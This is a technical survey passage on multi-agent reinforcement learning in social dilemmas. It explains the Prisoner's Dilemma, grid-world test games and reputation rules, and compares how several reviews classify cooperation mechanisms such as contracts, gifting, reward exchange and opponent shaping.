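# Algorithms for resolving social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning, grouped by mechanism

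## Why do learning agents fail to cooperate in social dilemmas?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant does best by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off when they all do. Common examples are fisheries, grazing land and irrigation systems, where each user gains by taking a little more but the resource collapses if they all take more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When each agent learns only from its own reward, a social dilemma usually ends in the outcome that is bad for all of them. Researchers have proposed several kinds of mechanism to remedy this, each of which changes the game or the learner so that agents benefit from cooperating.

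### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the best-known social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a paper on contracts between learning agents, uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
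| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns −1 and defecting earns 0. If the other player defects, cooperating earns −3 and defecting earns −2. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so a selfish player defects without needing to guess what the other will do. Two selfish players therefore get −2 each, although they would have got −1 each by cooperating.

The same table results if both players start at −2 and cooperating costs the actor 1 and gives the other player 2. If both cooperate, each has −2 − 1 + 2 = −1. A lone cooperator has −2 − 1 = −3, and its partner has −2 + 2 = 0. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes cooperation in this way, as paying a cost to give someone else a larger benefit. The dilemma arises because a player's own cooperation only lowers its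 payoff, and any gain depends on the other player cooperating.

Social welfare, the usual measure of how well a group does, is the sum of all agents' rewards or, in some papers, their mean. The sum is −2 when both agents cooperate, −3 when only one does and −4 when both defect. Because welfare doesn't depend on how rewards are divided, one-sided cooperation scores higher than mutual defection, even though the lone cooperator gets the lowest possible reward.

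Other numbers would do as well, provided they keep a certain order. The convention is to write R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, T for the temptation payoff of a lone defector and S for the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call a two-player game a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

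- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and fear is the worry that the other player will defect. An algorithm that removes greed does not necessarily remove fear. The running example has both, each of size 1. The game of Chicken has only greed, because a player whose partner defects does better by cooperating. The Stag Hunt has only fear, because nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, but a player whose partner defects does better by defecting too.

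### From single moves to learned policies

Cooperation is a single action in the payoff table, but in a shared fishery it means showing restraint over a long series of actions. A newcomer has to learn this behavior, and others can watch and react to it as it unfolds.

The formal model for these dilemmas is the Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given all agents' actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t, so later rewards count for less. Each agent's policy assigns probabilities to its actions given what it observes, which in most test environments is only a window around itself. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state.

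Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two separate sets of policies, one cooperating and one defecting. The long-run payoffs when these policies play each other from some starting state must satisfy the four conditions above. Cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set cut-offs on it, which leaves some policies in neither set.

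A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a Schelling diagram, in which two curves plot one agent's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. Greed means that the defection curve is higher when many others cooperate, and fear means that it is higher when few do.

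Whether agents learn to cooperate in a sequential dilemma depends on how hard each policy is to learn as well as on its reward, and a payoff table records only the reward. Leibo and colleagues compared two games that can both yield Prisoner's Dilemma tables. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and receive a larger reward if both are nearby when it is caught. Giving the agents larger neural networks increased defection in Gathering but reduced it in Wolfpack. The likely reason is that the difficult skill in Gathering is aiming at the rival, which is defection, while in Wolfpack it is coordinating the hunt, which is cooperation.

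### Why independent learners drift to defection

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward over time. Policy gradient methods, one large family, do this directly. They let the agent play, estimate the direction in which changing the policy's parameters (typically the weights of a neural network) would raise expected reward fastest, take a small step in that direction, and repeat. Q-learning, another family, estimates how much reward each action will lead to and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

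An independent learner applies such a method to its own reward and treats its co-players as part of the environment. This keeps learning tractable, but the environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem non-stationarity.

In the running example the drift to defection takes one line of algebra. Let p be the probability that the first agent cooperates and q the probability that the second does. The first agent's expected payoff is

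V₁ = −2 − p + 2q.

The first agent's expected payoff has a slope of −1 in p, whatever q is. Each gradient step therefore lowers p, and by symmetry the second agent's steps lower q, until both always defect. Total welfare is −4 + p + q, which has a slope of +1 in either probability, so each step lowers it even though each agent correctly follows the gradient of its own payoff.

Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. It is the only equilibrium in the single-shot game. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a social dilemma as a game in which no welfare-maximising policies form an equilibrium. This definition is narrower than the four inequalities because it excludes the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium that the players may fail to reach.

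In theory, repeating the game can make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose the two agents play the running example repeatedly and remember past rounds. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Defecting gains an agent 1 once and loses it 1 in every later round, so it lowers the agent's discounted return if γ is above one half. This equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its policy from any state of the game, including states that play never reaches. Subgame perfection rules out empty threats. Christoffersen and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to do a chore for any payment, so nobody offers one. This can be a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect, because the agent would do the chore once a good offer was in force.

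The repeated game has a cooperative equilibrium, but always defecting is also an equilibrium, and Lerer and Peysakhovich report that in a simple version with one round of memory it can attract learners more robustly than cooperation does. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran independent learners on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exact gradients, so noise could not explain the result. Over 50 training runs, the agents mostly ended in mutual defection, with an average reward of about −2 per round. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to the independence itself, since each learner treats the other as fixed and ignores its own influence on what the other learns. Early in training, a co-player with a random policy doesn't reliably punish defection, so defecting seems to have no downside. Once both agents have learned to defect, an agent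 that returns to cooperation alone loses 1 per round.

The evidence is against short-sightedness as a general explanation for defection. The threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation only among patient agents, but Leibo and colleagues found that agents that discounted future rewards less defected more readily in both Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering, removing a rival pays off later, so patient agents have more reason to do it. Independent learners also do not always defect. When apples grew back quickly enough in Gathering, the agents had no need to compete for them and left one another alone.

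### Cleanup, Commons Harvest and the Coin Game

Most of the algorithms in this field meet the same few test environments, all of them small grid worlds.

Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup, a public goods problem in which someone must give up reward to provide what everybody shares. Agents earn 1 for each apple they eat in a field. Apples grow more slowly as waste fills a separate river, and stop growing once the waste reaches a high enough level. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, but this earns it nothing and keeps it away from the apples. As long as somebody else cleans, an agent earns the most by staying in the field, but if every agent stays there, nobody eats. In the original version, the river is already saturated when an episode begins, so without cleaning the reward is zero for the whole episode.

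In Commons Harvest, by contrast, agents cooperate by holding back. Apples again earn 1 each, but an apple grows back only if others remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none, so a patch that agents strip bare stays empty until the episode ends. Each agent gains by picking quickly, although the group does better when agents leave enough apples for the patch to regrow.

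The game comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), in which independent learners went through three phases. At first the agents moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they had learned to pick efficiently, and the stock collapsed. At the low point they gathered less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. In the third phase, they learned to hit each other with a beam, included in this version of the game, that removes its target for 25 steps. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples recovered, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its starting level. A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably without the beam, so the overharvesting resulted from the presence of other agents.

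Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced the Coin Game (some papers call it Coins). Two players, each with a colour, move on a five-by-five board where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A player who leaves such a coin gives up 1 point and spares the other a loss of 2, which almost exactly matches the second reading of the running example. If both players grab everything, about half the coins they take have the other player's colour, and the gains and losses cancel. Pairs of selfishly trained agents came close to this, averaging 2 points per player, against 68 for pairs trained to maximise the joint total. A cooperator matched with a selfish agent finished at about −56.

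The rules vary between implementations, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The beam in Perolat and colleagues' Commons Harvest temporarily removes its target from the game, whereas in Hughes and colleagues' games it takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the user. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a fast re-implementation of these and other games, starts Cleanup with a clean river and uses lower regrowth rates in Commons Harvest.

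Guo and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for their versions. They found greed in Cleanup and fear in Commons Harvest and the Coin Game. In the latter two, agents did better by defecting when others defected, but not when everyone else cooperated. The Cleanup result fits the rules, but the Coin Game result is harder to accept because an agent still gets a reward of 1 for taking a coin of the wrong colour. The defectors in these diagrams had trained among other selfish agents and may have been poor at exploiting cooperators. Perolat and colleagues describe taking more from a commons as typically the better choice whatever the others do, which would mean both greed and fear.

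Agents that each learn from their own reward can earn far less than agents trained on a common reward. Guo and colleagues trained the same algorithm both ways, and the mean return was 39 with individual rewards against 164 with a common reward in the Coin Game, 67 against 420 in the open-map version of Commons Harvest, and 0 against 970 in Cleanup. However, training on a common reward requires a designer who controls every agent and can see every reward, and Hughes and colleagues note that privacy alone may prevent this. A common reward also makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions increased the reward, and it lets an agent collect its share while the others do the work.

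## Which algorithms use which mechanism?

The mechanisms researchers have proposed need less central control than a common reward does, but each still needs something like a public record of past behaviour or an authority that can enforce a deal. Most of the algorithms can be classified by what they change and who enforces the change.

An algorithm can change what agents know about each other, which actions they can take, what rewards the game gives them, or what each agent tries to maximise. These changes can be enforced by the agent's own designer, the other agents, or an outside authority such as the platform where the agents meet.

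### Eight groups of algorithms

Reputation systems change the information agents have by showing them how others behaved in the past. Agents then enforce cooperation themselves by treating known defectors worse than known cooperators. In competitive altruism (McKee et al., 2021), agents can track how much each of them contributes to cleaning the river in Cleanup. Anastassacos et al. (2021) studied which assessment rules, the rules that turn an observed action into a new reputation, lead learning agents to cooperate. Smit and Santos (2024) let reputations depend on group membership as well as behavior. They used the donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player can give up some reward to give the other player a larger one.

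Norms also rely on other agents, who enforce them by punishing violations. The Classifier Norm Model (CNM; Vinitsky et al., 2023) makes every punishment public and gives agents an extra reward for punishing behavior that the rest of the group punishes.

Commitments change the actions available to agents. Hughes et al. (2020) used joint-action contracts, which require two agents to carry out a joint action if both propose it. McAleer et al. (2021) and Ivanov et al. (2023) used a mediator, a third party that chooses actions for every agent that has delegated its decision. Both designs need something outside the agents to enforce the agreement.

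Contracts change the payoffs but not the available actions. In the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, agents agree beforehand to transfer reward to one another under stated conditions, and an outside authority carries out the transfers.

Gifts change payoffs too, but without a prior agreement. Lupu and Precup's gifting adds an action that gives reward to another agent. In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), by Yang and colleagues, each agent learns what to reward by working out how the reward will change the recipient's behaviour. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), by Phan and colleagues, agents swap tokens of a fixed value. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIVE, which replaces the fixed value with differences between the agents' rewards. Incentives can also come from a planner outside the game.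 *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) describes a planning agent by Baumann and colleagues that watches the players and hands out rewards or penalties. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a central agent by Hua and colleagues that learns which taxes and allowances to set.

Reward exchange gives agents shares in one another's rewards, regardless of how they act. Willis and Luck looked for the smallest share agents must exchange to learn to cooperate. In share trading, agents buy and sell their shares. D3C, by Gemp and colleagues, adjusts the mixture of rewards during learning, and Baker's Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences (RUSP) draws the shares at random.

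The designer enforces social preferences by writing them into the agent's learning objective. Prosocial learning adds other agents' rewards, inequity aversion penalises unequal rewards, and social value orientation (SVO) sets a preferred ratio between an agent's own reward and everyone else's. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with fairness.

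In co-player shaping, which also works inside the learner, the agent still optimizes only its own reward but accounts for how its behaviour will change what the others learn. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) came first, and model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) later removed the need for a differentiable model of the co-player.

| System and year | What it changes | What must be observable or enforced | Does reward move between agents? | Where tested |
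|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation** | | | | |
| Competitive altruism, 2021 | Information, objective | Each agent's contributions | No | Cleanup |
| Reputation dynamics, 2021 | Information | Reputations under a shared rule | No | Matrix games |
| Group-based reputation, 2024 | Information | Reputations, group membership | No | Donation game |
| **Norms** | | | | |
| CNM, 2023 | Objective | All punishments | No, punishment only removes it | Cleanup, a planting game |
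| **Commitments** | | | | |
| Joint-action contracts, 2020 | Actions | Matching proposals | No | Zero-sum games with several players |
| Pareto mediator, 2021 | Actions | The mediator's moves | No | Matrix games, a sequential dilemma |
| Mediated learning, 2023 | Actions | The mediator's moves | No | Matrix and repeated games |
| **Contracts** | | | | |
| Contracts with payments, 2023 | Payoffs | Agreed conduct, transfers | Yes | Matrix games, Cleanup, Commons Harvest |
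| **Gifts and incentives** | | | | |
| Gifting, 2020 | Actions, payoffs | Delivery of gifts | Yes, or new reward from a budget | Commons Harvest |
| LIO, 2020 | Payoffs | Co-players' actions and learning | Yes | Prisoner's Dilemma, Cleanup |
| Planning agent, 2020 | Payoffs | All actions | No, the planner supplies it | Matrix games |
| MATE, 2022 | Payoffs | Honest exchange of tokens | No, tokens add or remove it | Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin Game, Commons Harvest |
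| Learned taxation, 2023 | Payoffs | Taxes set by a central agent | Yes, through taxes and allowances | Sequential dilemmas |
| DRIVE, 2026 | Payoffs | Honest reports of reward | Yes | Prisoner's Dilemma, sequential dilemmas |
| **Reward exchange** | | | | |
| RUSP, 2020 | Payoffs | Random shares during training | Yes | Repeated and spatial dilemmas |
| D3C, 2022 | Payoffs | Learned shares | Yes | Sequential dilemmas |
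| Reward transfer commitments, 2023 | Payoffs | Fixed shares for an episode | Yes | A sequential dilemma |
| Share trading, 2023 | Actions, payoffs | Traded shares | Yes | Markov games |
| **Social preferences** | | | | |
| Prosocial learning, 2018 | Objective | Others' rewards | No | Stag Hunt games |
| Inequity aversion, 2018 | Objective | Others' rewards | No | Cleanup, Commons Harvest |
| SVO, 2020 | Objective | Others' rewards | No | Cleanup, a version of Commons Harvest |
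| Altruism with fairness, 2026 | Objective | Others' rewards | No | Sequential dilemmas |
| **Co-player shaping** | | | | |
| LOLA, 2017 | Objective | Co-players' parameters, or their actions | No | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin Game |
| M-FOS, 2022 | Objective | Co-players' play over many episodes | No | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin Game |

The differences in the third column explain why direct comparisons are rare. Mu and colleagues found only a few works that compare mechanisms, which they attribute to the mechanisms' different assumptions and information requirements. To compare LIO with reward exchange, for instance, an experimenter has to decide whether agents may know how their co-players learn. Reward exchange doesn't use this knowledge, but LIO needs it and has to infer it from behaviour if it isn't given.

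The fourth column matters when comparing welfare figures. Lupu and Precup tried three kinds of gift. In the zero-sum kind, the giver loses what the recipient gains, so total reward stays the same. In the other two, the giver loses no reward because gifts come from a budget, which is either fixed for the episode or topped up as the agent collects reward. Each of these gifts raises the sum of rewards even if no agent changes how it picks or cleans. MATE's tokens also create reward. A welfare figure for these systems is informative only if it counts just the reward from the environment.

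### The four classes of Du and colleagues

The best-known classification by mechanism, from Du and colleagues' review, sorts 28 algorithms into four classes. Ten use other-regarding preferences, meaning that agents take others' welfare into account or modify others' rewards. Another ten use other-influence, where agents account for how their actions will affect co-players' later behaviour. Three use reputation and norms, where agents check whether co-players follow social rules and adjust their own behaviour. The last five use contracts, in which agents commit to joint actions or promise future rewards.

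The eight groups keep much of this, but they split the preference class. An agent that cares about others' rewards and an agent that gives others some of its own can learn from identical rewards. Suppose that in the running example each agent learns from half its own reward plus half its partner's. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent −1, mutual defection −2, and one-sided defection −1.5. Cooperating is better whatever the other does. The numbers are the same whether a designer has written the half-and-half weighting into each agent's objective or the agents actually hand over half their rewards.

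The difference appears when someone replaces one of the agents with a selfish one. If the weighting was only a preference, the new agent can defect alone and earn its owner 0, where the old agent earned −1. If the agents really exchange half their rewards, the new agent's owner gets −1.5 and would have done better to keep the old agent. A social preference therefore lasts only as long as every designer keeps it, while an enforced exchange also holds among selfish agents. For this reason, gifting and D3C, which Du and colleagues list under preferences, belong with the mechanisms that move reward. This fits a passage on ways of extending a game, where Du and colleagues mention gifting and reward exchange alongside contracts as means by which agents directly affect each other's rewards. D3C fits slightly awkwardly under reward exchange because it keeps adjusting the shares while the agents learn.

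LIO is excluded from the influence class for a similar reason. Du and colleagues accurately describe it as an extension of co-player shaping, since a LIO agent chooses the rewards it gives by looking ahead to how the recipient's policy will change. But LOLA can influence a co-player only through its moves in the game, while LIO needs a channel for giving the co-player rewards. Anyone deciding whether LIO would work in a given setting must first check whether such a channel is possible there. The drawback of this grouping is that it separates LIO from LOLA, although their mathematics is closely related.

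The contract class has three types. A joint-action contract makes defection unavailable once two agents have agreed to cooperate, and transfers no reward. Contracts with payments leave defection available but make it less rewarding. Reward exchange has no conditions, so this type includes Willis and Luck's transfers, share trading and RUSP. An authority enforcing a contract that rewards agents for cleaning the river must be able to tell who cleaned, whereas one enforcing an exchange of shares needs to know only the rewards and can redistribute them at the end of the episode.

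Reputation and norms are harder to separate, because both depend on public information about behaviour. CNM would fit reasonably well under either heading. The difference is that reputation requires agents to recognise one another, since a reputation belongs to an individual. A CNM agent learns which kinds of behaviour bring punishment, and it can apply that knowledge to an agent it has never met.

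Some of the 28 algorithms fit none of the eight groups well. Several train one cooperative policy and one selfish policy, and switch between them according to how the co-player behaves, as in tit-for-tat. These resemble co-player shaping because they leave the game unchanged and the agent itself does the enforcing, but they react to what the co-player has done so far without predicting what it will learn. The social influence method of Jaques and colleagues also fits poorly. It rewards an agent for changing what others do, which alters the objective as a social preference would, but the added reward does not depend on how well the others fare.

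### Two borderline cases

DRIVE appeared after Du and colleagues' review, so it is a fair test of the two questions. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward. This difference is added to the reporter's reward and subtracted from the neighbour's. Suppose that, in the running example, a lone defector has just earned 0 facing a cooperator whose average reward is −3, and only the defector reports. The difference is −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0.

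DRIVE clearly changes payoffs. Like inequity aversion, it uses reward differences, but inequity aversion only adds a penalty to an agent's own objective and doesn't change the other agent's reward. Altmann and colleagues count both as peer incentives, along with public sanctions. It is less obvious who enforces the change in DRIVE, because the agents have no gift action. The protocol works only if each agent reports truthfully and accepts the deduction, and the defector in the example would have done better to stay silent. In practice, whoever builds the learners has to install the protocol in all of them, which makes DRIVE resemble reward exchange. However, the amounts depend on how the agents have recently fared rather than on fixed shares, so DRIVE fits better under gifts and incentives.

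With more than two agents, DRIVE is also no longer a pure transfer, because each agent applies only the lowest of the differences it receives. If the same defector faces two such cooperators, it loses 3 in total and each cooperator gains 3, so the sum of rewards rises by 3.

Surveys classify RUSP differently. Du and colleagues list it under contracts, while Mu and colleagues put it next to SVO. RUSP, Baker's method, randomises how much of each other's reward the agents receive and leaves them uncertain about the amounts. The agents haven't agreed to these shares and can't refuse them, which counts against calling them a contract. The designer of the training environment imposes the shares, and they apply whatever the agents do, which matches reward exchange. But the case is close, because if the shares end after training and the agents then earn only their own rewards, only their learned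 behaviour remains. Grouping RUSP with social preferences, as Mu and colleagues do, then looks better.

### How other surveys sort the same systems

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into four families of game-theoretic mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. Its placements often differ from those of the other surveys, as the table below shows for nine systems. A dash means that the survey does not place that system.

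| System | Eight groups | Du and colleagues | Mu and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifting | Gifts and incentives | Preferences | Peer rewarding | Outside the four families |
| LIO | Gifts and incentives | Influence | Peer rewarding | – |
| D3C | Reward exchange | Preferences | Agreement | – |
| RUSP | Reward exchange | Contracts | Social value orientation | – |
| Share trading | Reward exchange | Contracts | Peer rewarding | Contracts |
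| CNM | Norms | Reputation and norms | Agreement | Reputation |
| Joint-action contracts | Commitments | Contracts | – | Contracts |
| Mediated learning | Commitments | – | – | Mediation |
| LOLA | Co-player shaping | Influence | Opponent shaping | Repetition |

Mu and colleagues first divide the field by who interacts, into cooperation among artificial agents, cooperation between agents and humans, and the use of agents to help humans cooperate with each other. The division matters because people tend to cooperate less with a partner once they know it is a machine, so a mechanism that works among agents may work less well with humans.

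In the part on artificial agents, Mu and colleagues separate the planner's view from the participant's. A planner can redesign rewards for the whole group. A participant controls only one agent and must deal with whatever opponents it meets, so it is left with methods such as LOLA and tit-for-tat. This distinction is useful to a firm that runs a single agent in someone else's system, and it is less explicit in the eight groups.

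Their subdivision of the planner's methods is less helpful. It sorts them by whether the motivation comes from the agent itself or from other agents. One of its categories, agreement, contains contracts, CNM, D3C and agents that imitate their partners' cooperativeness. But a contract needs an authority to enforce it, CNM needs a way to punish and a public record, and imitation needs none of these. They also count reputation as an intrinsic motivation, probably because competitive altruism adds a reward term. That term penalises an agent for contributing more or less than the group average, and Du and colleagues note that it has the same form as inequity aversion. Classifying the system by its reward term, though, makes it easy to overlook that it also depends on information about contributions.

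Fatima and colleagues group algorithms first by type of learning. Besides reinforcement learning, they cover evolutionary learning, in which successful strategies spread through a population, and best-reply learning, in which an agent models its opponent and responds to the move it expects. They list mechanisms within each type, so reputation appears under both reinforcement learning and best-reply learning. They classify LOLA as best-reply learning because it anticipates the opponent, even though it is also a policy gradient method. They also place Ivanov and colleagues' mediator under best-reply learning, in the trust and reputation category, while describing it as a hybrid that uses reinforcement learning.

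This arrangement makes it hard to follow one mechanism across the literature, but there is a good reason to keep the types of learning apart. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) notes that most research on cooperation mechanisms has assumed natural selection or social learning, where strategies with higher payoffs spread. Those results do not necessarily apply to agents that learn from their own rewards, and the paper derives separate conditions under which the mechanisms stabilise cooperation among reinforcement learners.

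Fatima and colleagues also cover mechanisms outside the eight groups. Agents may choose their partners, have simulated moods, or have an aspiration level, a payoff below which an agent counts a result as a failure and becomes less likely to repeat the action. In the running example, suppose both agents aspire to −1.5. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, which satisfies both, so they repeat it even though neither cares about the other's reward. Mutual defection satisfies neither, and one-sided defection leaves the cooperator dissatisfied, so in both cases at least one agent tends to change its action. An aspiration level changes the learner, and the learner's designer enforces it, but it isn't a social preference. The survey concentrates on two-player games, and its lists of mechanisms for reinforcement and best-reply learners don't include contracts.

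*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a software platform for agents that both compete and cooperate, takes its classification scheme from management science. The four classes are interdependence and complementarity, trust and reputation, collective action and loyalty, and sequential interaction and reciprocity. They describe relationships between firms that are both partners and rivals. Interdependence, for example, is a feature of the firms' situation, not something a designer adds to make cooperation worthwhile. The scheme has no separate class for payments or enforceable agreements.

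Tewolde and colleagues use the strictest definition of a mechanism. It must leave players free to act as they would have in the original game, and it must not create new reward. The second condition excludes gifts from a budget, MATE's tokens and a planner that funds rewards itself. They also leave out social preferences, because they aim to get cooperation from players who maximise only their own payoff.

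This strictness lets Tewolde and colleagues prove a result that covers all four families. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each family can support that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The result holds for repetition if play is likely enough to continue, and for reputation if the records are also detailed enough. All four families can therefore sustain mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

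But the theorem identifies which outcomes are possible and does little to predict which ones learners will reach. Unconditional defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, and when Tewolde and colleagues tested agents built on large language models, the amount of cooperation varied widely between mechanisms. Sorting by equilibrium also hides differences between learning algorithms. LOLA belongs to the repetition family because it relies on future rounds, but that family also includes the independent learners that mostly defected in the same repeated game.

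## How does reputation make cooperation pay?

In a large population, two agents may meet only once, so neither can return the other's help later. Under indirect reciprocity, other agents learn that an agent helped its partner, and they help that agent in turn. A defector keeps the reward it would have given up by helping, but its later partners know what it did and refuse to help it.

Most of the theory uses the donation game, in which a player who cooperates gives up c so that the partner gains a larger amount b. In the running example, c = 1, b = 2, and both players act at once. Besides an assessment rule, a reputation system for this game needs an action rule, which determines how an agent treats a partner with a given reputation.

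### Four-bit assessment rules

The simplest systems give every agent a public label, good or bad. After an encounter, an assessment rule sets an agent's new label from its action and its partner's label. A rule assigns one bit to each of the four possible cases, 1 for good and 0 for bad, so there are 16 possible rules. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) write the bits in the order of the columns below.

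| Rule | Defects against bad | Defects against good | Cooperates with bad | Cooperates with good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring (0011) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple standing (1011) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stern judging (1001) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The order of the cases is a convention. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the cases with a good partner first, so image scoring becomes 1010 but stern judging stays 1001.

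A discriminator is an agent that cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. Suppose agent X defects against a good partner and becomes bad, and agent Y, a discriminator, then refuses to help X. Under image scoring, Y becomes bad too, even though X was a defector, while under stern judging Y stays good. If Y had helped X instead, it would have become bad under stern judging but stayed good under simple standing.

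Image scoring is a first-order rule because it depends only on the action. Second-order rules, such as stern judging, also use the partner's label, and third-order rules add the actor's own previous label. According to *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), most studies cover encounters between one donor and one recipient, and it is still unclear how higher-order rules behave in larger groups. This gap matters for games like Cleanup and Commons Harvest, where each action affects everyone at once.

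### When a good reputation is worth its cost

Suppose all agents are good and all discriminate. In the running example, an agent that always cooperates gets −1 per round. If it defects once, it gets 0 in that round and becomes bad. Its next partner refuses to help, so the agent gets −3 while it cooperates to restore its label, then returns to −1 per round. By defecting, it gains 1 and then loses 2 a round later. With a discount factor γ, cooperating is better if 2γ > 1, or γ > 1/2. The threshold is the same for an agent that defects in every round, since a loss of 2 follows each gain of 1. For other costs c and benefits b, the condition is γ > c/b.

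Permanent retaliation between two fixed partners gave the same threshold of 1/2. With reputation, though, the punishers are strangers, who need a reason to punish.

Under image scoring, discriminators have a reason to help bad partners. A discriminator that refuses saves 1 now, but it is labelled bad and loses 2 in the next round. If γ is above 1/2, as cooperation requires, it does better by helping bad partners too. But if everyone helps everyone, defectors lose nothing. Under stern judging, an agent that refuses a bad partner saves 1 and keeps the good label it would lose by helping, so refusing is better by 1 + 2γ. Under simple standing, the agent keeps its good label either way, so refusing is better by 1.

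*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives conditions of this kind for reinforcement learners. For image scoring, the condition is γq > c/b, where q is the probability that an agent sees its partner's label. Agents assume a partner is good when they cannot see its label, so some of them still help a defector. In the running example, γ must be above 0.83 when q = 0.6, and no γ below 1 is high enough when q is 0.5 or less.

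This result assumes that agents always defect against bad partners and learn only how to treat good ones, so they cannot be tempted to help bad partners. The analysis also covers the "leading eight", a family of assessment rules with matching action rules that includes simple standing and stern judging. All eight are stable when agents always see labels and γ > c/b.

Stable here means that learners who already follow the cooperative strategy, or nearly do, will stay with it. This does not guarantee that defectors will learn to cooperate, but in the paper's simulations, agents that began by always defecting could reach each of the eight strategies. According to the analysis, they escape defection by chance. Agents that learn from small samples of encounters have noisier estimates, so they leave a bad equilibrium sooner.

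### Learning under a fixed rule

The learners in an earlier experiment did much worse. Anastassacos and colleagues imposed stern judging on ten agents, which met at random 200 times per episode for 10,000 episodes. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores one value for each situation and action, with γ = 0.99. When the benefit was five times the cost, γ needed only to exceed 0.2 to meet the condition. Evolutionary models predict 70 to 75% cooperation at that benefit, but the agents cooperated hardly more than under a rule that labels everyone bad. When the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation still reached only about 40%.

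The paper's explanation is that defection remains an equilibrium even under a good assessment rule, because a good label brings no benefit if nobody acts on the labels. Reputation turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt. Early in training, when all the agents behave erratically, an agent's label also predicts its actions poorly.

A second reason may be that the learner didn't take its own label into account. The paper lets action rules depend on both players' labels, but it describes the learner's state as the opponent's label alone. If the table left out the agent's own label, it couldn't record the advantage of being labelled good, so the estimated value of the next encounter would be the same after defecting as after cooperating. The agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* see both labels, which might partly explain their better results.

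Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies, both with the benefit of helping set at five times its cost. One was to seed the population with agents that always discriminate. Cooperation rose abruptly once these agents made up 20% of the population, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes. The remaining agents learned to discriminate too. They had no reason to cooperate unconditionally, because under stern judging an agent that helps a bad partner loses its good label.

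The other remedy, introspection, changes the learner's reward to

R = αU + (1 − α)S,

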